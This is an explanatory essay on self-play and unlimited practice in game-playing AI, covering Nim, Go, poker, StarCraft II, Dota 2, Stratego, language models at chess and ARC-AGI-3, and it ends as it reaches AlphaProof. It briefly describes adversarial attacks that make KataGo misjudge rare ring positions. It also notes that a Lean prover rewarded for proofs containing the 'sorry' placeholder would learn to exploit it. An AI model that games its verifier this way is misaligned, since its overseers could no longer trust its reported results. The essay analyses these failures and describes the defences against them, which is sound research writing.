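Parity is whether a number is odd or even. Neural networks struggle with it because they learn gradually, by picking up features that make their predictions slightly better. In chess, part of the board often gives a clue, since a player who is a queen ahead on the visible half is probably winning. But if one digit in a column of ones and zeros is hidden, the others give no clue about whether the total is odd or even. A network that has worked out nine-tenths of the calculation may still do no better than guessing, so it gets little signal that it is making progress.

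Self-play also produces wrong training labels. Early in training, both sides play almost at random, so a player with a winning position often loses, and the program learns from a label that marks the position as lost. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can keep a network from predicting the parity of moderately long strings any better than chance.

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to check that parity was the cause. In the first, they replaced the network with a lookup table that stored a separate entry for each five-heap position. The table reached about 80% accuracy and picked the best move about twice as often as the network. In the second, they kept the network but let each player take counters only from certain heaps, which makes parity irrelevant. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned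 it within ten rounds of training. They conclude that on this small board, self-play had explored enough positions and the main obstacle was the network's difficulty with parity.

These experiments don't establish that self-play can never master Nim. The network was small, the search used only 50 to 100 simulations per move in training, and the authors say they did not set out to prove the task impossible. Riis later found a way around much of the problem. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* page reports that a network that sees only the current position stays near chance, while one that also sees the previous position can learn. In the example above, the opponent changed the heap of 5 from 101 to 010, flipping all three digits, and the right reply flipped all three digits of another heap. A network that sees the change can learn to match it without working out the parity of the whole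 board. But a person who understood the game made this change to the input, and more self-play alone had not led to it.

### Quantity and coverage

A program can play millions of games against itself and still rarely encounter certain kinds of positions, because self-play produces only the positions that its own moves lead to.

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the repair experiments, KataGo's developer says the ring attack works because rings are rare in self-play and come in many kinds. KataGo learns ordinary fights between large groups well because they come up often, but too little of that learning carries over to rings. Rings also differ in size, in how solid they are and in what lies inside them. A defence has to cover every kind, while an adversary needs to find only one that KataGo misjudges.

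The "gift" attack exploits another rare case. Most Go rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, which this rule forbids. According to KataGo's developer, the exact form of the rule makes no difference to the best move in well over 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes are harmless in normal games, and KataGo's network doesn't recognise the exception.

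Training puts little pressure on a program to fix rare mistakes. If a mistake always loses the game but comes up in only one self-play game in 100,000, fixing it would raise the program's win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. But an opponent who can bring about that position in every game would always win.

Coverage matters less if a learner can extend what it knows to positions it has never seen. A person who understands the Nim rule can play a 50-heap board perfectly on the first try. The lookup table did fairly well without the rule because self-play had visited enough of the small board's positions. The network can't store every position of a larger game, so it has to generalise, and it generalised poorly on Nim. In Go, networks generalise very well across ordinary positions but poorly to rings of stones. Self-play is therefore most likely to leave weaknesses in positions that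 its games rarely reach and where skill learned from other positions doesn't carry over.

### Superhuman on average and in the worst case

These programs still beat everyone at normal Go. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which Shin, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo with a two-stone head start and extra time because the organisers wanted roughly equal chances. Shin won 2–1, according to the website Live in the Future, but Go Magic says that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

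The comparison with human players is partly unfair to KataGo. The adversary could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as it needed, while nobody can play a million games against an unchanging human champion to find a weakness. Such a search might well find one, since people have blind spots too. But a human player who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game, and Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily teach novices the defence. KataGo's network does not change between games unless someone retrains it, so the same trick works again.

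Average-case and worst-case performance are therefore different standards. Let w(o) be a program's win rate against opponent o, and p(o) the share of its games that it plays against that opponent:

average case = Σ_o p(o) · w(o)

worst case = min_o w(o)

KataGo's average win rate against ordinary human opponents is close to 100%. At 4,096 simulations, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked won only 2.7% of its games against one adversary, so its worst-case win rate is at most 2.7%. A better adversary could lower that bound. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a reprinted news article, quotes David Wu, who first developed KataGo, as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the repair study, has started calling them "typically superhuman".

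Zhou and Riis draw a related distinction between a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. A champion can play many positions badly if it can keep the game from reaching them. Under these definitions, the KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked was neither a champion nor an expert, because the adversary started from a normal board and steered the game into positions that KataGo played badly.

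Claim (a), that unlimited scored practice is enough for superhuman skill, holds for Go on the average standard, but these results contradict it on the worst-case standard. The average also depends on who is playing. Before 2022, hardly anyone would have tried to make KataGo build a ring. After Wang and colleagues published the attack, the mix of opponents, p(o), could shift towards players who knew it, and an unpatched copy of KataGo would then lose more games despite being no worse at Go.

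## Poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Stratego

In poker, Stratego, StarCraft II and Dota 2, players see only part of the position, whereas in chess, Go and Nim they see all of it. StarCraft II and Dota 2 also run in real time instead of in turns, and offer a huge number of possible actions at every moment. A computer can still generate and score unlimited practice in all four games, so they test whether claim (a), that such practice is enough for superhuman skill, holds beyond games like chess.

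### Why poker players must bluff at random

A chess player loses nothing by always playing the best move, but a predictable poker player gives away their cards. Suppose Anna and Ben are playing for a $100 pot. Anna draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and Ben can't see it. She can check, which ends the hand and reveals the card, or bet $50. If she bets, Ben can fold and give her the pot, or call by putting in $50. Anna always bets with a winning card, so she only has to decide how often to bluff with a losing one.

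If Anna never bluffs, Ben folds whenever she bets. If she bluffs with every losing card, Ben always calls and makes $50 a hand on average. Her best plan is to bluff with one losing card in three. Then one bet in four is a bluff, and Ben, who risks $50 to win $150, breaks even whether he calls or folds. He should call two bets in three, which makes Anna's bluffs break even too.

Game theorists call this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Anna could tell Ben exactly how often she bluffs, and he still couldn't take advantage of it. But she has to choose at random when to bluff, because he could exploit any pattern.

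### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Many poker programs find these rates through counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. After each round, the program works out how much better or worse each action would have done than its current mix of actions, and adds the difference to a running total called regret. In the next round, it plays each action in proportion to its regret, ignoring actions whose regret is negative:

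R_T(a) = Σ_t [v_t(a) − v_t(σ_t)]

σ_(T+1)(a) = max(R_T(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R_T(b), 0)

Here σ_t is the mix of actions in round t, v_t(a) is the value of taking action a at this decision, and R_T(a) is the action's total regret after T rounds. The value v is called "counterfactual" because the program calculates it as if the player had tried to reach this decision, weighting each possible hidden card by the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead there.

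Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 50%. Anna bets with a winning card in 0.5 of all hands and bluffs in 0.25. Calling is worth 0.25 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = $12.50 to Ben, and folding is worth nothing. His current mix is worth $6.25, so calling gets a regret of +6.25 and folding gets −6.25. The next rounds go like this, with regrets totalled at the end of each round:

| Round | Anna bluffs | Ben calls | Bluffing | Checking | Calling | Folding |
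|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 6.25 | −6.25 | 6.25 | −6.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 6.25 | 18.75 | 6.25 | −56.25 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −12.50 | 25.00 | 6.25 | −50.00 |

In round 2, Anna bluffs every time and Ben always calls, so her bluffs lose money and she cuts back. The rates keep rising and falling, but their averages over many rounds approach one third and two thirds. Mathematicians have proved that the averages approach an equilibrium in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

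### Pluribus

Noam Brown and his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, used this approach in Libratus, which beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Quanta Magazine reports that it finished $1.7 million ahead after 20 days in January 2017. Their next program, Pluribus, played the six-player version, and they published the results in *Science* in 2019.

Pluribus first computed a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against itself, without data from human games. To keep the computation manageable, it grouped similar hands and considered only a few bet sizes. During a match, it improved on this strategy by searching a few moves ahead. The search let each opponent continue with any of four strategies, which were the rough strategy and versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. Without these alternatives, the search might have chosen a plan that worked only if nobody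 adjusted to it.

Computing the rough strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $150 to rent. Pluribus then played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, and won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). The standard error was 2.5, even after a statistical correction for luck, so the result was good evidence that Pluribus had an advantage but left the size of that advantage uncertain. In a separate test, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and also won on average.

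These matches matter more than the theory because, with three or more players, regret minimisation may not find an equilibrium strategy, and even an equilibrium strategy can lose money.

### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, put up buildings, train an army and try to destroy the enemy's base. They see only the areas near their own units. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's network to imitate 971,000 human games, instead of starting from random play. This training alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players.

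A player choosing actions at random in StarCraft II almost never builds a working economy and an army, then finds the enemy and wins. A game lasts thousands of steps, so it is hard to tell from the final result which steps helped. When DeepMind's researchers removed the human data in a test, the programs were far weaker. Human games also kept AlphaStar's play varied. Programs trained by self-play tend to settle on a few strategies and lose the ability to beat others, so DeepMind rewarded AlphaStar for following build orders from human games and penalised it for straying too far from humanlike choices.

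AlphaStar then trained for 44 days in a league. Its main programs played against one another, against frozen earlier versions and against "exploiters", which trained only to find weaknesses. By one estimate, the league played about 60,000 years of games. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act and made it move a camera around the map as people do. In October 2019, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This was not a superhuman result, because the remaining 0.2% includes the best professionals.

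### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned the game without human replays. A game takes about 20,000 steps, compared with around 80 moves in chess, and the program had 8,000 to 80,000 actions to choose from at a typical step. It trained for ten months, and OpenAI put its total practice at about 45,000 years of play. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat them.

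OpenAI supplied a good deal of human knowledge in other ways. Its staff wrote a reward that gave credit for things like collecting resources. Berner and colleagues say these extra signals were important for successful training. Hand-written scripts bought the heroes' items. OpenAI also restricted the game to 17 of the 117 heroes and removed several items that let a player control extra units. The program read the game's data directly and could take in everything visible to its team at once, while a person has to click around the map.

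In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, and its 42 losses were to 29 of those teams. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but excluding them only lowers the win rate to 99.0%. OpenAI Five was clearly superhuman in this restricted version of the game, but the results don't cover the 100 heroes that were excluded.

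Much of OpenAI Five's training served to adapt it to changes in Dota 2 and the software. OpenAI later trained a second version from scratch in the final setup, using about a fifth of the computation. The second version won over 98% of its games against the original.

### Stratego

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The opponent sees where the pieces are but learns what a piece is only when it fights. In hold'em, a player holding two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, few enough for a computer to keep a probability for each. Stratego has far too many possible arrangements to list, more than 10^33 according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

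DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego from scratch by self-play and didn't search ahead during games. In self-play, a network's strategy can keep swinging, as the bluffing rates did in the poker example. To counter this, DeepNash's training penalised the network for moving too far from a reference strategy. According to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, once training settled on a solution, that solution became the next reference, and the process repeated.

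DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, which Google DeepMind (2022) calls the largest online Stratego platform. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and co-author of the research, predicted in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that DeepNash would also do very well at the World Championship. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues judge in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025) that earlier efforts fell short of the best humans.

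The Stratego program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer in July 2025 with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports that Ataraxos also won 39 games and lost two against top players at the World Championship.

Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, with no database of human games, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). One network arranges the pieces, another chooses moves, and a third estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are from how they have moved. Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026) explains that before each move, the program generates a set of likely arrangements of the hidden pieces and tests its options against them. This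 lets it look ahead without considering all 10^33 possible arrangements.

Infobae reports that the training cost less than $8,000 and took a week on 16 graphics processors, plus four more days on another four. The researchers estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices, or roughly 400 to 550 times as much.

The learning algorithm is also fairly ordinary. A group that included several of Ataraxos's developers found that carefully tuned general-purpose methods did as well as or better than methods built on game theory on standard test games. Researchers had long assumed that the game-theory methods would easily win in games with hidden information, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. Ataraxos uses one of these general-purpose methods and keeps each update small.

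### Whether people would adapt

Some critics argue that AlphaStar's results overstate its skill because it stopped learning once training ended. They say a short match gives a person little time to find its weaknesses, but a good professional who played it 100 times in a month would work out how it plays and start winning. Some top players suspect that its win rate levelled off among the few hundred Grandmasters because those players could meet it repeatedly and learn how it plays.

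Nobody ran that match. AlphaStar played anonymously on the public ladder, so its rating is weak evidence of how it would do against opponents who had studied it. One earlier game supports the critics. The professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost 5–0 to AlphaStar in December 2018, then beat it in January by repeatedly landing a few units in its base, which drew its whole army back each time. But he faced a new version with less training and a more restricted view of the map, so adaptation may not explain his win.

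Other games allow better tests. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* says that Niemeijer knew the program's strategy was fixed and that he could look for weaknesses throughout the three-week series. De Boer considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. Niemeijer still won only one of the 20 games.

A longer test comes from Generals.io, an online game in which two players expand across a grid and hunt for each other's base in real time, with most of the map hidden. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, ran one unchanging program on the public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly rankings. Against the player the community regards as the best ever, it won 189 games and lost 67. He may have improved along the way, which the totals wouldn't show, but 256 games gave him plenty of time to find a reliable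 way to win.

People don't always catch up with a fixed program, even when they have the time. In Go, people did learn to beat one, but only after another program had found its weakness. A long match would probably have been harder for AlphaStar than for Ataraxos, because AlphaStar had no lead over the best players.

The critics have a stronger case when the game itself changes. Eight days before the match against OG, OpenAI moved its program to a new version of Dota 2. A professional can read the list of changes and adjust the same afternoon, but OpenAI's engineers had to modify the network and continue its training, which they did more than 20 times in ten months.

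### What computation and human data contributed

| | Practice | Human data | Restrictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | 8 days on one server | None | Equal chips at the start of every hand | Beat professionals by about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands |
| AlphaStar | 44 days, about 60,000 years of play | 971,000 games | Limits on its speed and view | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| OpenAI Five | 10 months, about 45,000 years of play | No games, but a hand-made reward and scripts | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed | Beat the champions 2–0, won 99.4% of public games |
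| Ataraxos | 163 million games | None | None on the 40-piece game | Beat a four-time champion 15–1, with 4 draws |

Progress on hidden information came mainly from better algorithms. DeepNash used far more computation than Ataraxos but was weaker. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) have since used improved search to build a superhuman program for a version of chess in which players see only part of the board. Computation mattered more in long games with many possible actions. OpenAI Five, for example, used a fairly standard algorithm on an enormous scale.

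Human data was most useful where a beginner almost never wins, because a program learns very little from unlimited practice if the score hardly ever reflects what it did. But there are other ways to get a program started, and OpenAI rewarded its program for smaller achievements. In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues placed the two bases two to six cells apart, so that even random play sometimes captured one, and moved them further apart as the program improved. The new program won 22–1 against an earlier one that copied human games and had reached only the top 25. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, though, so this doesn't establish that AlphaStar could have done without its human games.

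Human data is harder to replace when a program has to cooperate with people. Copies of a program could practise bidding or negotiating with each other indefinitely and still settle on signals that no human partner would understand. The AI system that beat bridge champions in 2022 played a simplified version without the bidding, the phase in which partners exchange information about their cards, according to Clubic. Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, reached the top 10% of an online league, a result its creator called human-level.

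## Language models at chess and at games they have not seen

The programs described so far each learned one game. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained for a much wider range of work and can attempt any game described in text. If such a model plays a game well without having practised it, that is evidence against claim (b), that skill gained through practice doesn't spread to other tasks.

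### Chess

In August 2025, Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, opened its Game Arena with a chess tournament for eight general language models. The models received each position as text and could not use a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. A model lost the game if it proposed four illegal moves in a row, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lost in the first round largely because it couldn't find legal moves.

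Magnus Carlsen, who commentated on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800. Against the best chess program of 2024, rated 3643, a player rated 1200 should expect to score less than one point in a million games. Carlsen based his guess on a handful of games, so the exact gap is uncertain, but o3, which won the tournament, played like a casual club player.

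At the time, o3 was one of the strongest models at mathematics and programming, and its training text almost certainly included a great deal of chess writing, but neither made it good at chess. A book can teach an opening, but after fifteen moves the position is usually one that no book covers, and the player has to work out what to do. The evidence from August 2025 therefore favoured (b).

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, that language models often choose illegal moves in board and card games when simply asked for a move, and that their play lacks strategic depth. But their comparison model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025, so this isn't evidence about the models of late 2026.

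A chess rating measured without tools also understates what a general system can do. A model that can run software could start the chess engine Stockfish and pass on its moves. That would be cheating in a tournament, but it would work for someone who only wanted good moves.

### The argument from new games

Language models have at least encountered chess in training. Julian Togelius, Georgios Yannakakis and Sam Earle argued in a 2026 position paper that a game the system has never seen is a harder test, and that AI still failed it. *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary from Togelius's engineering school, NYU Tandon, explains why they think the main approaches fall short.

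Programs trained by reinforcement learning become experts at the exact game they practised, but changing the colours or positions on the screen can be enough to make them useless. Programs that search ahead are more flexible because they calculate the consequences of each move, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models play unfamiliar games badly. When they succeed at well-known games, they often rely on software built for that game to interpret the screen, keep notes and carry out the moves.

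Togelius and his co-authors explain language models' success at programming by treating programming as a well-designed game. It has clear rules and goals, and a programmer finds out immediately whether the code runs and passes its tests. Developers have also trained language models on it extensively. On this view, excellent code is no more a sign of general ability than AlphaZero's skill at Go.

Some researchers have proposed that a general game player should learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation. They judged this standard far beyond the systems of early 2026.

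### AI GameStore

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, measured how far language models fell short of people at new games. They sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games, and selected 100 popular ones that suited short sessions. A language model then wrote a simplified version of each, and human players asked for corrections until it worked and was reasonably fun. Rewriting the games made it less likely that the exact game had appeared in a model's training data, though similar games may have.

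The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played all 100 games for up to two minutes of game time each. Because the models respond slowly, the software paused the game after every second of play so the model could choose its actions for the next second. At each pause, the model received a description of the game and its controls, the latest screenshots and actions, and a scratchpad of its own notes.

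The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 8.5 on a scale where the median human score in every game is 100. According to the abstract, the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most games, but the detailed results are slightly better. The models made some progress on about two-thirds of the games, usually reaching 10% to 30% of the median human score and occasionally beating it. On the other games, roughly 30% to 40% of the total, they scored less than 1% of the median.

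The overall figure is so low partly because it is a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them and so drops sharply when some are close to zero. Suppose a model scores 25 on 65 games and 1, the lowest score that Ying and colleagues allow, on the other 35. Its ordinary average is 16.6, but its geometric mean is

25^0.65 × 1^0.35 ≈ 8.1

The models did about as badly on the games that don't need fast reactions, so slow reactions don't explain the failures. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or discovering rules that the description left out. The memory result is hard to interpret, though, because a model kept only its scratchpad from earlier turns. Experiments with another set of games have since shown that this kind of restriction can greatly lower scores.

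### ARC-AGI-3 and its hidden rules

ARC Prize released that set, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small turn-based games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, notice a block move, and discover much later that the block has to reach a certain shape. Later levels combine the rules the player has already worked out.

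The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of the world would help little. They also ran up to a million random moves on each game to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck. They keep 110 of the 135 games private, and gave those different rules and made them harder than the public ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on this test, so the claim doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

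The score depends on how many actions a program needs compared with people. For level l, let h_l be roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a_l the number that the program took. The level score is

S_l = min(1.15, h_l / a_l)²

Level 2 then counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. If a program completes the first k of n levels, its score for the game is

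E = min(Σ_(l≤k) l, Σ_(l≤k) l · S_l) / Σ_(l≤n) l

A program that completes the first three levels of a five-level game with exactly as many actions as the human baseline scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on each of those levels, each level's score S_l falls to 0.25 and the total falls to 10%. ARC Prize stops a program once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so trying everything until something works earns almost nothing.

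People lose points in this system too. OpenAI estimated from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. Testers who give up on a level get no points for it, and about half of those who finish use more actions than the baseline.

At release, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An ordinary reinforcement-learning program had done better on an earlier preview of the games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of these tests, gives it 12.58%. But general models improved very quickly over the next six months:

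| Model | Date in 2026 | Official score with the standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

OpenAI announced a different figure for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%. Both scores come from ARC Prize and use the same 55 private games, but the harnesses were different. A harness is the software around a model in a test that supplies its tools, memory and input format.

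A language model usually reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards this private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

In July, OpenAI found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost track of its early moves. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the record, as it does in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

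For Astra, memory mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several reasoning settings, including these:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 62.7% score is the one comparable to the earlier models' scores, because those models took the test under the same minimal conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison credits the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness.

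Still, 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do in practice, because the Provider Adapter gives the model the kind of memory it has in everyday use. ARC Prize's main objection to special harnesses was that people could build their own solutions into them. In its tests, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games.

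The harness also can't explain the whole improvement. With similar memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% in July, even on the easier public games. The figures for Claude are less clear. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with the official score of 30.16%. ARC Prize doesn't release its private games for general use, so this run was presumably on the public ones, and the two scores aren't directly comparable.

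### How much Astra's result proves

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels in these games. On average, it used 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to learn the games less efficiently than people, and thought that even a system that solved them might need many more actions.

This measure counts only actions in the game, not Astra's enormous amount of prior training or its reasoning between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

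A more serious doubt is whether Astra had practised on similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a developer could do this. A language model invents new puzzles of a given type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the correct ones, perhaps millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used those tests' numbering of the colours without being given it.

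ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones to guard against this. In its account of Astra's result, it doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained on generated lookalikes. If OpenAI did, the result would partly be another example of success through unlimited practice, across a family of games instead of one. Otherwise, it would be strong evidence against (b). Researchers test (b) more directly when they train language models on games and then measure other skills, because they know what the training contained.

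By September 2026, language models could play unfamiliar games that were short, turn-based puzzles, so the statement that they can't play unfamiliar games is out of date. It was fair in March, when the best official score was 0.50%. Astra is also no longer the newest model. By 30 November 2026, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking based on users' votes, listed GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

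The same caution applies to AI GameStore's published scores. The seven models it tested all came out in 2025 and played without the kind of memory that helped Astra so much. They would probably do better with it, but AI GameStore also includes games of timing and physical movement, which ARC-AGI-3 leaves out.

It is still an open question whether a model can meet the standard that Togelius and his co-authors set. A person can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, and the games have fixed rules and a definite end, so they can't test whether a model could keep learning for thirty hours. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. OpenAI mentions some longer games. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends.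 But one win in the sequel to a popular game is weak evidence, since much of what people have written about the first game probably applies to the second.

### Writing the missing simulator

Every computer game is a program, so a model that programs well may be able to write the simulator that a new game lacks. This could set programming apart from the other games that models have practised, although Togelius and his co-authors treat it as one more of them.

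Lehrach and colleagues tested this idea. They gave a language model the written rules of a game and records of play, and it wrote a Python program that could do three jobs:

- work out the position after any move
- list the legal moves
- recognise when the game is over.

For Nim, the first part of the program would subtract counters from a heap, the second would list how many counters a player could take from each heap, and the third would check whether any counters remained. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also uses, then chose a move using this program. The language model also wrote a rough formula for judging positions, to reduce the searching needed. For games with hidden information, it wrote a function that estimated what the player couldn't see.

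This division of labour avoids the weaknesses that language models had at chess. The search considers only moves that the program lists, so it makes an illegal move only if the program encodes the rules incorrectly. It also looks many moves ahead, whereas a model that names a move directly may rely on similar positions in its training text.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten games, five of which had hidden information. They invented four of the games for the study, so no model could have read about those four. The method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine games. That result shows little skill if Gemini played most of the games badly, and it doesn't establish that the method could beat a human expert.

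The result matters mainly because the program the language model wrote is both a simulator and a verifier. Lehrach and colleagues used it to search for moves, but a developer could also use it to generate millions of self-play games and train a specialist, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. A general model could then produce unlimited training data for a game from a page of rules.

This weakens claim (c), that most valuable tasks lack such practice. The claim assumes each task has a fixed supply of practice. For a game with written rules, that supply now depends on whether a model can write the program correctly, and models have become much better at programming.

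A model playing ARC-AGI-3 isn't given the rules and has to infer them from what happens on the screen. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another of its programs compared the first program's predictions with what happened in the game.

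Other developers have built agents around the same idea. *Schema* (2026) tests an agent that writes programs to discover how an unknown environment works. The test covers all 25 public games, which have 183 levels by the paper's count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho, which can build and test a program of the game's rules before it plans its moves. In July 2026, its developers reported a score of 100% on the public games, for $2,986. ARC Prize warns that scores on these games aren't a valid measure of progress, because developers can study the games while they build the agent.

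A simulator that is slightly wrong can still ruin a plan. If it predicts the result of each move correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a sequence of 50 moves entirely right only 0.99^50 ≈ 61% of the time. Search makes the problem worse because it selects moves with the best predicted outcome. If the simulator mistakenly lets a player walk through a wall, the search is likely to select a plan that uses that shortcut.

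In a game, the player discovers such a mistake at the next move, when the block stops at the wall, and can correct the program with almost no effort. Other tasks give slower and less definite feedback. A language model could take a few minutes to write a simulation of how shoppers respond to a price rise, but only real shoppers' behavior could show whether the simulation was right, and no shop can raise its prices a million times to test it.

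## Mathematics and programming contests with automatic checking

Proving a theorem involves no opponent or final score, so a program can't learn mathematics simply by playing against itself. But a computer can check a proof written in a sufficiently exact language, and the check can replace the result of a game. Similarly, a computer can check code by running it on test cases. With a checker and a large supply of problems, a developer can turn either subject into an unbounded-data domain. Both are also valuable work, so they test claim (c), that most valuable tasks lack such practice, as well as claim (a), that such practice is enough for superhuman skill.

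### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user states a theorem and then applies commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Suppose the theorem is that for every number n there is a larger prime. One tactic could introduce p, the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. That leaves two goals, proving that p is prime and proving that p is larger than n. When no goals are left, a small core program called the kernel checks the whole argument, starting from the axioms.

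Even this verifier must be used carefully. Lean lets users write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof step, and a program rewarded for proofs containing "sorry" would soon learn to use it instead of proving theorems. The developers of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, rejected any tactic that used the placeholder and checked every finished proof a second time to make sure it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

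### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof's network first learned to predict text from a large collection of code and mathematics, then trained on about 300,000 individual steps from Lean proofs that people had written. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, started from random numbers.

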